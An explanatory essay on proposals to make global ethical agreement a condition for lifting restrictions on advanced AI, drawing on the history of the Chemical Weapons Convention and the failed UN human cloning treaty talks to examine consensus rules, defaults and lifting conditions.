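# Making global ethical consensus a precondition for AI development

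## What a consensus condition is

Many proposals to ban or pause advanced artificial intelligence (AI) specify when the restriction should end. In some, the end point is a date, a test or a number. Others make development wait for agreement: scientists must agree that the technology is safe, the public must accept it, or the world's states must settle what anyone may use it for. Some of these proposals concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and others concern superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks).

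A consensus condition would make AI development wait for ethical agreement. Whether it is a moratorium, meaning a halt intended to be temporary, or in practice a ban with no end date depends on who has to agree and on what. Governments and scientists have already faced this question over chemical weapons, human cloning and heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations.

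### Conditions for lifting a restriction

A lifting condition is the stated circumstance under which a ban, pause or limit relaxes or ends. For example, if the managers of a block of flats find a loose railing on the roof terrace, they might lock the door and put up a notice saying "Closed until the railing is safe". The lifting condition is "until the railing is safe". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates conditions that relax a restriction by a step from conditions that end it for good. The term "lifting condition" covers both.

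The managers could define "safe" in two ways. "Closed until the residents agree that the railing is safe" is a consensus condition, a lifting condition that is met when some group of people or states agrees. "Closed until the railing bears 200 kilograms" is a measurable condition, which is met when a number, test result, date or count reaches a stated value. An engineer can run the load test whatever the residents think, but only the residents can meet the consensus condition.

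The default is what the rules allow while the condition is unmet. In the terrace example, the default is that the door stays locked. The managers could instead have left the terrace open until the residents agreed to close it, and the same residents, with the same opinions, might then have used it all summer.

Each kind of condition has its own weakness. A railing can pass a load test and still be rusting inside. Residents who know about the rust can take it into account, but it may be hard to tell when they have agreed. Finke describes the same tension in limits on AI. A good condition should track whether the risk has fallen, even when companies with money at stake are working to satisfy its wording. It should also be clear when someone has met the condition, and Finke expects that improving either quality will generally weaken the other. In principle, a consensus condition tracks the risk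 well because people can weigh everything they know, but it loses that advantage if they withhold agreement for reasons unrelated to the risk.

### What people may have to agree on

"Until we agree" doesn't specify what the residents must agree on, and there are at least four possibilities. They may have to agree that the railing will hold, or on how the terrace can be used, such as allowing laundry but not barbecues. They may have to agree that the terrace should be open at all, since a tenant on the top floor can accept that the railing is sound and still want the door locked because of the noise. Or they may have to agree on who decides, which could be the tenants, the owners or the managers.

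Agreement on safety depends on values as well as evidence, although safety looks like the most factual of these and the one on which evidence should help most. Finke considers a council of experts that estimates how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm over a period such as 25 years, with and without a treaty. A government could accept the council's figures but reject its verdict because it worries more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or because it tolerates more risk than the council does. Finke's alternative is to give the council a narrower task, such as judging whether researchers have solved a list of specified technical problems, modeled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That is easier to judge, but governments must first agree that the list is the right one.

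People can agree on some uses of a technology before others. The residents can hang out laundry while they still argue about barbecues. Partial agreement is harder when the question is whether a technology should exist at all, and a better load test gives someone who objects on principle no reason to change their mind. If a proposal combines these two questions, safety researchers may therefore be expected to settle a dispute that their results cannot settle.

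The question of who decides comes first, because a group cannot know whether it has agreed until it has settled who its members are. Requiring consensus on membership too could lead to a regress, since people would first need to agree on who decides membership. United Nations bodies have a practical way to avoid this. In a note on its working methods, UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, explains that committees commonly settle substance by consensus but should vote on procedure, because procedure can control the outcome on substance.

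### How much agreement is enough

The strictest standard is unanimity, under which every participant actively agrees. People often confuse it with what diplomats call the consensus rule, a weaker standard under which a decision passes unless a participating state formally objects. A state can therefore dislike a text and still let it through. In an example given by UNCITRAL, France's representative did not oppose a recommendation on a draft convention about bills of exchange, but put on record that the draft had shortcomings and that France was not committed to it. Under the consensus rule, delegations count as having joined the consensus unless they expressly stand aside.

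A large majority is a different standard from consensus, and the choice between them can reverse a result. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, so the text failed. Hardly any country had changed its position a few days later when, as the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts, the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

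Bodies that can vote may rarely do so. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules provide for voting when members cannot reach consensus, yet Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* finds very few votes in 30 years. Members value consensus too highly to vote more often. UNCITRAL had held only one formal vote by 2007, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat.

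Rough convergence of opinion is looser than any of these. Technical standards bodies use the definition in Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), which is general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to reconcile the arguments. It need not imply unanimity. Resnick, in a 2014 document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adds that participants must address every objection but need not accommodate it. This works well enough for getting past a stubborn minority, but somebody has to judge which interests are important and whether an objection has been properly answered.

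Requiring agreement only among experts limits whose agreement counts, but one of the other standards is still needed to set how many must agree. Health researchers have long dealt with this in Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers a questionnaire in at least two rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers in between. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The panel behind *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* (2026) decided in advance that at least 75% of the experts, meaning ten or more, had to accept both a statement and the evidence for it. A lifting condition written this way would be both a consensus condition and a measurable condition.

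The threshold is less objective than it looks, because whoever picks the experts and writes the questionnaire has a good deal of influence over whether it is met. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison by Lange and colleagues in which the same 75% threshold produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales. Barrios and colleagues found that participants tended to move towards the group once they learned that agreement exceeded 75%. When agreement was below the threshold, there were signs that some deliberately answered against the group. Mixed panels also agree on fewer points than uniform ones.

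Roughly 26% of Delphi studies never define consensus, according to the review *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023). The review also distinguishes agreement with a statement from agreement among participants, a difference that is easy to overlook when setting a condition for lifting a ban. If experts all conclude that a technology is dangerous, they have reached a consensus, but the ban stays in place.

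### Why the default matters most

Three hypothetical countries, Arden, Belmar and Castra, disagree about a new technology. Under one treaty, each may develop it until all three agree to forbid it. If Arden and Belmar want a ban but Castra objects, development continues. Under another treaty, nobody may develop it until all three agree to permit it. If Arden and Belmar want to proceed but Castra objects, development remains prohibited. Under either treaty, one objector is enough to preserve the default, so the drafters who chose it have decided the outcome of every disagreement in advance.

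Suppose that all three governments want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging the technology. The chance that at least one misjudges it is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

| Rule | A harmful technology goes ahead | A beneficial technology stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to forbid | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three decide | 10.4% | 10.4% |
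| All three must agree to permit | 0.8% | 48.8% |

With ten countries instead of three, the larger figure rises to 89%.

The reasoning comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They mainly discuss cases where any one agent can act alone, so the most optimistic judgment in the group prevails and the group does too much. They point out that cases where any one agent can spoil an initiative have the same formal structure in reverse, so the most pessimistic judgment prevails and the group does too little. They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he is not released because one giantess refuses.

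A rule can require consensus either to adopt a decision or to reject it, and the world trade system has used both kinds. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a ruling in a trade dispute needed consensus, so a single objection could block it. The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that a ruling now stands unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against those rulings, still need consensus. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the body's vacancies. The United States did not support the proposal, and the selection did not start.

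The percentages in the table are correct only if the governments' errors are independent. If all three governments rely on the same scientific reports, they will tend to be wrong together, and if they are always wrong together, every figure in the table becomes 20%. The table also assumes good faith, without which a lone objector is in an even stronger position. UNCITRAL repeats a warning that where consensus is the only method of deciding, one participant can "hold the others to ransom". In most UN bodies, any member can demand a vote, so a lone objector can delay a decision but cannot prevent it.

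These points don't settle which default is correct. The best reason to forbid by default is that, as Bostrom and colleagues note, mistaken action does more harm when nobody can undo it. Countries can release next year what they wrongly held back this year, but they may be unable to recall what they wrongly released. This argument, however, depends on the objector eventually agreeing. If the objection is one of principle or national interest, waiting another year changes nothing, and people keep losing the benefits of a technology that would have been safe.

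### Five questions for each case

Proposals differ on so many of these points that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

1. Who must agree? The answer may be states, experts, the public or some combination, and it includes how many of them must agree.

2. On what must they agree? Safety, acceptable uses, the existence of the technology and the choice of decision-maker call for different kinds of argument.

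3. What holds meanwhile? The default need not be all or nothing. A government can forbid one use and allow research, or cap the scale of a project without stopping it.

4. Who certifies that the condition is met? In a UN committee the presiding officer announces that the members seem to agree, and any delegation can contradict the announcement on the spot. In a Delphi study the researchers count the answers. Phrases such as "broad societal consensus", which a 2015 summit statement applied to heritable genome editing, or "broad scientific consensus", from the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes in full, come with neither a number nor a judge.

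5. What happened? The parties may have reached agreement, or lifted the restriction without it, or gone on waiting. It also matters whether people kept to the default in the meantime, because a condition that everyone ignores delays nothing.

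## Chemical weapons: a century to agree on permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest the world has come to agreeing on how people may use an entire science. Chemistry is dual-use, meaning the same compounds and skills serve peaceful and military ends. Manufacturers need phosgene to make plastics, and in the First World War it killed more soldiers than any other gas. The German chemist Fritz Haber made cheap fertiliser possible and also directed the first large gas attack. Governments took 94 years to get from their first treaty on gas weapons to the Convention, and they still disagree on some points.

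### From one kind of shell to a ban on first use

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, or gas released from anything other than a projectile. It applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and lapsed once a state outside the agreement joined either side. The United States never signed. Britain joined only in August 1907, according to the British foreign ministry's record (FCDO, 1907).

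On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim that it had complied. Britain and France soon used gas as well. According to The Trench, a research site on chemical and biological disarmament, the declaration "had not held up". By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 people and injured about a million.

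In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that banned gas warfare and restricted submarines. The treaty could take effect only if all five ratified it. France did not ratify because it objected to the submarine clauses, so the ban on gas never took effect.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 avoided that problem because it bound each state as soon as that state ratified. It banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, ratified with reservations under which they would observe the Protocol only towards other parties and could retaliate if an enemy used gas first. In practice, these reservations made the Protocol a ban only on first use.

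The Protocol let every state develop, make and store chemical weapons, and states that kept the right to retaliate in kind needed a stock of them. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. Some parties also broke the Protocol. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when both countries were parties, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s.

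### The American dispute over tear gas and herbicides

The United States signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. In 1926 the chemical industry, veterans and the army's chemical branch lobbied against it, and the Senate did not approve it. By the time President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, the debate centered on Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels and herbicides to strip forests and crops. The UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3 in December 1969, with 36 abstentions and the United States opposed, to declare that the Protocol covered any chemical agent of warfare with toxic effects on people, animals or plants.

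The Ford administration ended the domestic deadlock without settling how to interpret the Protocol. It still maintained that the Protocol covered neither tear gas nor herbicides, but it renounced the first use of both in war as national policy, with exceptions such as clearing vegetation around American bases and controlling rioting prisoners. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously. States can evidently agree on conduct while disagreeing about what a rule means, though most people mean more than this by ethical consensus.

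The 1993 Convention settled only part of the dispute. It forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but allows them for domestic policing. It mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognises that other agreements and principles of law prohibit them as a method of warfare but doesn't define the prohibition.

### How the Convention separates permitted from forbidden chemistry

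The Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It handles dual use through the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II, which NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

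The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Article VI gives every member the right to make and use toxic chemicals for these purposes. Lawyers call the whole arrangement the general purpose criterion. Experts worked it out in League of Nations committees after 1925 and, as The Trench recounts, first set it out in full in a draft disarmament treaty of 1932 to 1934. States put it into the Convention about sixty years later.

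Chlorine illustrates the rule. A waterworks may keep tanks of it to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier loads it into a barrel bomb. A waterworks that held a hundred times more than it could use would have to explain why, because the quantity would no longer fit the purpose. A ban based only on a list of substances would have had to either leave chlorine out or stop waterworks from using it.

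The Convention does contain lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these guide inspections and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. The Schedule 1 ceiling in the table below comes from the OPCW's page *Controlled Chemicals*. The other thresholds come from the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* and an inspection table, both by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

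| Category | Example | A plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | Special rules; at most 1 tonne a year per state | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
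| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some | 200 tonnes a year |

NACWC specifies that the lower figure in the last row applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Those elements are ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas, so a plant that handles them could more easily switch to making weapons. A manager can check all these thresholds against a production log without forming a view on ethics, but the purpose test applies at any quantity and needs judgment.

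In one case, the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits an activity until other members agree to it. Members must destroy their old chemical weapons factories, but a state with a compelling need may ask to convert one to peaceful use. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, decides whether to allow the conversion and on what conditions. This consent requirement covers a few dozen factories and has never applied to the rest of the chemical industry.

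### Consensus with a fallback vote

The Convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The United States ratified four days before that date, and Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified that November. Neither could have delayed the Convention by waiting, whereas the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The negotiators also ruled out reservations to the main text, so states could not attach them as many had to the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

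For later decisions, *Article VIII* of the Convention combines consensus with a fallback vote. On matters of substance, the Conference first seeks consensus. If it finds none, the chair postpones any vote for 24 hours and spends that time trying to bring the members together. If they still disagree, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting is enough, so a lone objector can delay a decision by a day. The Trench explains that the negotiators added the vote because they foresaw differences that more talking would not resolve.

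The Executive Council, whose 41 members meet between conferences, has a stricter rule. A decision needs votes from two-thirds of all members, or 28, so any 14 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining.

The fallback does not cover every decision. An amendment to the treaty's articles fails if a single member votes against it, so the list of permitted purposes is very hard to rewrite. Changes to the schedules are easier, since they can go to an ordinary Conference vote if a member objects. When a state requests an urgent inspection of a suspect site, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This is a milder version of the reversed rule that the WTO applies to trade rulings. No state requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule works under pressure.

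Members have used the fallback vote on the most divisive questions. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The vote had a "political cost", according to CBW Events, a group that follows these meetings. Later that year, because of the same disagreement, members failed to reach consensus on the budget, which included money for the new work.

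In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions do not count under the Conference's rules, so 85% of the votes were in favour. If they had counted, support would have been 64% and the proposal would have failed.

Another vote in 2021 concerned the permitted purposes themselves, one of which is law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces had pumped a fentanyl-like aerosol into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. This raised the question of whether such a use counted as law enforcement. The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)* describes the vote, in which the prevailing members declared aerosols that act on the central nervous system inconsistent with that purpose. The Convention had been in effect for 24 years, but its members could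 settle this question about one of the four permitted purposes only by outvoting those who disagreed.

### Results up to 2026

By 2023 the Convention had 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. In July of that year the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, which completed the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. The Convention had originally given its first members until April 2007 to finish.

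Weapons outside the declared stockpiles remain. In November 2026 China complained that Japan had missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China and was at risk of missing the next one in 2027 (Xinhua, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026).

Syria is the clearest case of a member cheating. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, while the OPCW suspected about 100 more. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical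 weapons watchdog*. Syria and Russia denied it. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had punished a member in this way, according to Newsday.

Under the terms of that suspension, the Conference would restore Syria's rights only after the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the required measures (OPCW, 2025). Few such conditions are this clear; this one named both the tasks and the person who would certify them. Assad fell in December 2024, and the Executive Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany counts 67 sponsoring states in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

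The Council cited a "significant change in circumstances". Syria had not yet finished its list of tasks and, by Taha's account, had taken only "initial steps" towards destroying the remnants that inspectors had identified. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls the first such effort since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in November OPCW staff identified what they believed to be more weapons equipment. Members reached agreement before the work was complete because the government had changed, and they apparently trusted the new one to finish it.

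The poisonings with Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, tested the Convention differently. In March 2018 attackers used one against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No schedule listed these agents at the time, but the general purpose criterion already made their use as poisons illegal. In 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related compound that the expanded schedule did not list, so the ban on its use again depended on the general purpose criterion.

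The war in Ukraine has revived the argument over riot control agents. In 2024 an OPCW investigation found tear gas in samples from the front but did not identify who had used it. That year the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2026 Russia accused Ukraine of the same, according to *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026).

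Russia again failed to win a seat on the Executive Council in November 2026. Its ambassador objected that states with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to Теляшев (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. If those states vote together, they can block any substantive decision.

### Whether the precedent supports waiting

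Nearly every state accepted the Convention's single list of permitted uses for a powerful technology. Someone who wants AI development to wait for global ethical agreement can cite this as evidence that such agreement is possible. But chemical research and industry continued while states worked towards the list, and until 1997 most states could legally go on developing the weapons as well. If the delegates of 1899 had forbidden new industrial chemistry until states agreed on its purposes, and agreement had taken just as long, Haber's fertiliser process would have had to wait until 1993. Pressure from an idle industry might have led states to agree sooner, but not necessarily on better terms.

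Agreement also followed mass use. The Geneva Protocol came after the First World War, and Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s gave new urgency to the talks that produced the Convention. For people who fear that advanced AI could do irreversible harm, a precondition is meant to make states agree before a disaster, and the history of chemical weapons offers no example of that.

States also agreed on fairly little. They ruled out using poison as a weapon and left almost everything else to the open-ended phrase about peaceful purposes, so nobody had to decide whether pesticides do more good than harm. A rule based on intention also barely addresses accidents. If the danger is an AI system that does harm its developers never intended, even a complete and universally accepted list of permitted purposes might not reduce it.

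Sceptics doubt the agreement changed much, because armies may have given up a weapon they had little use for. Gas drifts with the wind, troops with masks and suits can survive it, and contaminated ground slows an advancing army. In the First World War, gas caused about 1% of military deaths. Later users often aimed it at people who had little protection and could not retaliate in kind, such as Ethiopian soldiers and Syrian civilians. Fear of retaliation explains at least as well as the Protocol why Germany and the Allies held back from using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. In 1985, eight years before the Convention, the US Congress ordered the destruction of the country's existing stockpile.

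The United States and the Soviet Union kept large stocks of chemical weapons for decades, which is odd if the weapons were nearly useless. Members of the Convention also spent tens of billions of dollars destroying their stocks and let foreign inspectors into military depots and private factories. If they had merely lost interest in the weapons, they would have left the old shells in their bunkers. Even governments accused of using chemical weapons seem to recognise the taboo. Syria denied its attacks and did not defend gas as a legitimate weapon, which suggests that it expected an open admission to harm it.

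Most plausibly, chemical weapons' limited military value made agreement easier, and the treaty then made it harder for governments to change their minds. The destruction of the stockpiles is good evidence that the treaty played a part. It is weaker evidence that states would accept similar limits on something they badly want, and many governments expect advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power.

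## Human cloning: agreement on one use, deadlock on another

In February 1997 news leaked that scientists in Scotland had produced a lamb, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. She was the first mammal cloned this way, and governments around the world hurried to ban human cloning or to announce that they had already banned it. Four years of talks at the United Nations ended without a treaty. Agreement had looked much easier to reach than it had been for chemical weapons, because nobody had yet cloned a person and almost every government opposed doing so.

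### One technique, two uses

To make Dolly, the scientists removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg. They fused the egg with a body cell from another sheep and gave it a jolt of electricity. It then began to divide like an ordinary embryo. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, puts the number of failed attempts at 250.

Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same steps in a human egg. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a woman's womb so that she could bear a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. They hoped to turn these cells into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it would carry the patient's own DNA. Langlois (2017) points out in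 *The global governance of human cloning* that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation don't accept the distinction. In their view, research cloning also creates a human being and then kills it.

Some opponents of reproductive cloning feared that a clone would feel bound to repeat the life of the person it came from, and most people on both sides agreed that the procedure was too dangerous to try. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 11 names reproductive cloning as an example of a practice that violates human dignity and that states should not permit. The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration a year later, but it was not legally binding.

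### A ban that would expire

American advisers had already proposed a way to ban cloning without first settling the ethics. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (June 1997), the National Bioethics Advisory Commission advised Congress to prohibit anyone from trying to create a child by cloning. The commission found ethical and religious traditions divided on many of the moral questions, but its members agreed that the technique was not yet safe to use in humans. They asked for a sunset clause that would end the ban after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethical and social issues. Research on cloned animals and on human DNA and cell lines would continue.

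A ban with an expiry date ends on a known date unless its supporters find a majority to renew it, whereas a ban that can be lifted only by consensus continues until its opponents secure that consensus. The commission wanted a long public debate about cloning, but an inconclusive debate could not have prolonged the ban by itself.

Critics thought the expiry date weakened the ban too much. "A five year ban is no ban at all", said RAFI, a campaigning organisation later renamed ETC Group. It expected the biotechnology industry to wait until the outcry faded, and the moral burden to pass to a new president and Congress. The objection has some force, because the ban could expire before anyone had made the technique safe. The commission's answer was the report, which would at least have given Congress the evidence before it had to choose.

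President Clinton took up the proposal within days, in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997). A draft bill in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council gave the commission four and a half years to report on whether the prohibition should continue. Congress never passed the bill. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo, including for research, but the Senate never voted on the counterpart bill.

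A 1998 Israeli law prohibited human cloning for an initial five years while an advisory committee studied the moral, legal, social and scientific questions, according to the UN summary of remarks by Israel's delegate in a November 2001 debate. Israel's parliament renewed the ban in 2004.

### The Franco-German proposal and its rival

By 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, were promising to produce a cloned baby within two years. France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. They left out research cloning because they did not believe a wider ban could win enough agreement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, agreed without a vote to start work.

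Without a treaty, cloning remained legal wherever national law did not forbid it. An international restriction therefore required agreement, whereas a consensus precondition for AI would restrict development until states agreed to allow it. The number of states that agreed also mattered, because a majority can adopt a treaty but it binds only the states that join.

Every speaker in the first year of talks opposed reproductive cloning. Spain, the United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. By 2003 the draft for this wider ban had 45 sponsors, and the draft for a ban on reproductive cloning alone had 14. The American plan would also have imposed a moratorium on cloning human embryos until states concluded the wider treaty, halting the disputed research during the negotiations.

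Some of their reasons were moral. The Holy See considered creating an embryo in order to destroy it a worse offence than creating a child. Spain argued, in a memorandum reproduced in the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), that the same principles condemned both uses. Other reasons were practical. The laboratory work was the same for both uses, so Spain and the United States thought that nobody could stop a researcher from implanting a cloned embryo once it existed. Spain also expected many people to read a ban on one use as permission for the other, and warned of an illegal trade in human eggs. Nigeria feared that scientists would get the embryos they needed from developing countries.

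Supporters of the narrow treaty disagreed among themselves about research cloning. Britain, Japan and Belgium hoped that it would lead to new treatments, while Germany prohibited it at home. C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, which favoured the wider ban, reports that Germany's legal adviser called leaving research cloning out of the treaty a "tactical consideration" in a race against irresponsible scientists. In the October 2002 debate, according to the United Nations summary, he objected to mixing "consensual and non-consensual issues". Norway's government opposed both uses but backed the Franco-German plan because it feared that insisting on banning both at once would delay any ban.

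France and Germany also tried to address the worry about implied permission. Their draft stated that banning reproductive cloning did not authorise any other kind, left each country free to adopt stricter laws, and promised talks on a second treaty as soon as the first was ready. Liechtenstein's delegate argued that such a treaty would discourage unethical conduct in every state without encouraging it in any, while many countries would be unable to sign the wider treaty.

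### Four years of votes

The figures in this table come from the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The UN library's record of the resolution (United Nations, 2005) confirms the last row.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee postpones the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
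| 9 December 2003 | General Assembly shortens the delay to one year | No vote | | |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee recommends a declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly adopts the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

Iran proposed the postponement on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, arguing that more time might produce a better basis for consensus. Most leading supporters of the narrow treaty, including France, Germany, Britain, China and Japan, voted to postpone. They had wanted a treaty urgently, so they probably preferred delay to risking a majority vote for the total ban. The United States, Spain, Italy and Costa Rica voted against postponement. Belgium said a vote on either draft would be divisive. Nigeria's delegate, who wanted a total ban, recalled that the committee had already postponed the subject for a year in 2002 and, according to the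 United Nations account, asked whether the next delay would be four years.

The United States and Costa Rica tried to reverse the committee's decision in the full Assembly. Aschwanden reports in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that they settled for a shorter delay, apparently because they lacked the votes for their own treaty. Members agreed to the shorter delay by consensus, according to UN News' *General Assembly delays debate on reproductive cloning treaty by a year* (2003). In November 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by giving up on a treaty and starting work on a non-binding declaration.

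In February 2005 Belgium proposed that the UN declaration on human cloning quote UNESCO's sentence against reproductive cloning. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that 59 states voted for this, 47 voted against and 41 abstained. All of them said they opposed reproductive cloning, so the 47 presumably objected because singling it out suggested that research cloning was different.

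The declaration calls on governments to ban all forms of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. A government that considers research cloning compatible with both can read this as permitting it. Russia supported the text, hoping states would leave room for research cloning. The United States supported it as a call to ban every form. Britain read it in much the same way and voted against it for that reason. Canada, which prohibited all cloning at home, also voted against it. Spain had argued for the total ban in 2002, but after a change of government in 2004 it voted against the declaration too.

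### How one disagreement blocked an agreement

Suppose a government objects to both uses of cloning, and there are three possible results: a treaty banning both, a treaty banning only reproductive cloning, or no treaty. If it prefers them in that order, it should accept the narrower treaty once it can't get the wider one. It will refuse only if it thinks the narrower treaty is worse than none, or if it expects to get the wider one by holding out.

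The sponsors of the total ban gave the first reason openly, arguing that a partial ban would legitimise the research. The second reason is an inference, but it fits their conduct. Every state disliked the idea of cloned babies, which gave the sponsors leverage they would have lost once the narrow treaty was complete. Singapore's delegate complained in 2005 that those who wanted to ban medical cloning had "hijacked" the shared concern. The supporters of research cloning would not give up possible treatments to get a treaty against reproductive cloning, which they could ban at home.

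Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar dispute over herbicides and addressed them only in the preamble, which let the ban on poison gas go ahead. This worked because the governments that objected to herbicides still wanted the rest of the treaty. Demanding consensus on all acceptable uses of AI would risk the same deadlock as over cloning, since a government could withhold agreement on an easy question until others accepted its position on a hard one.

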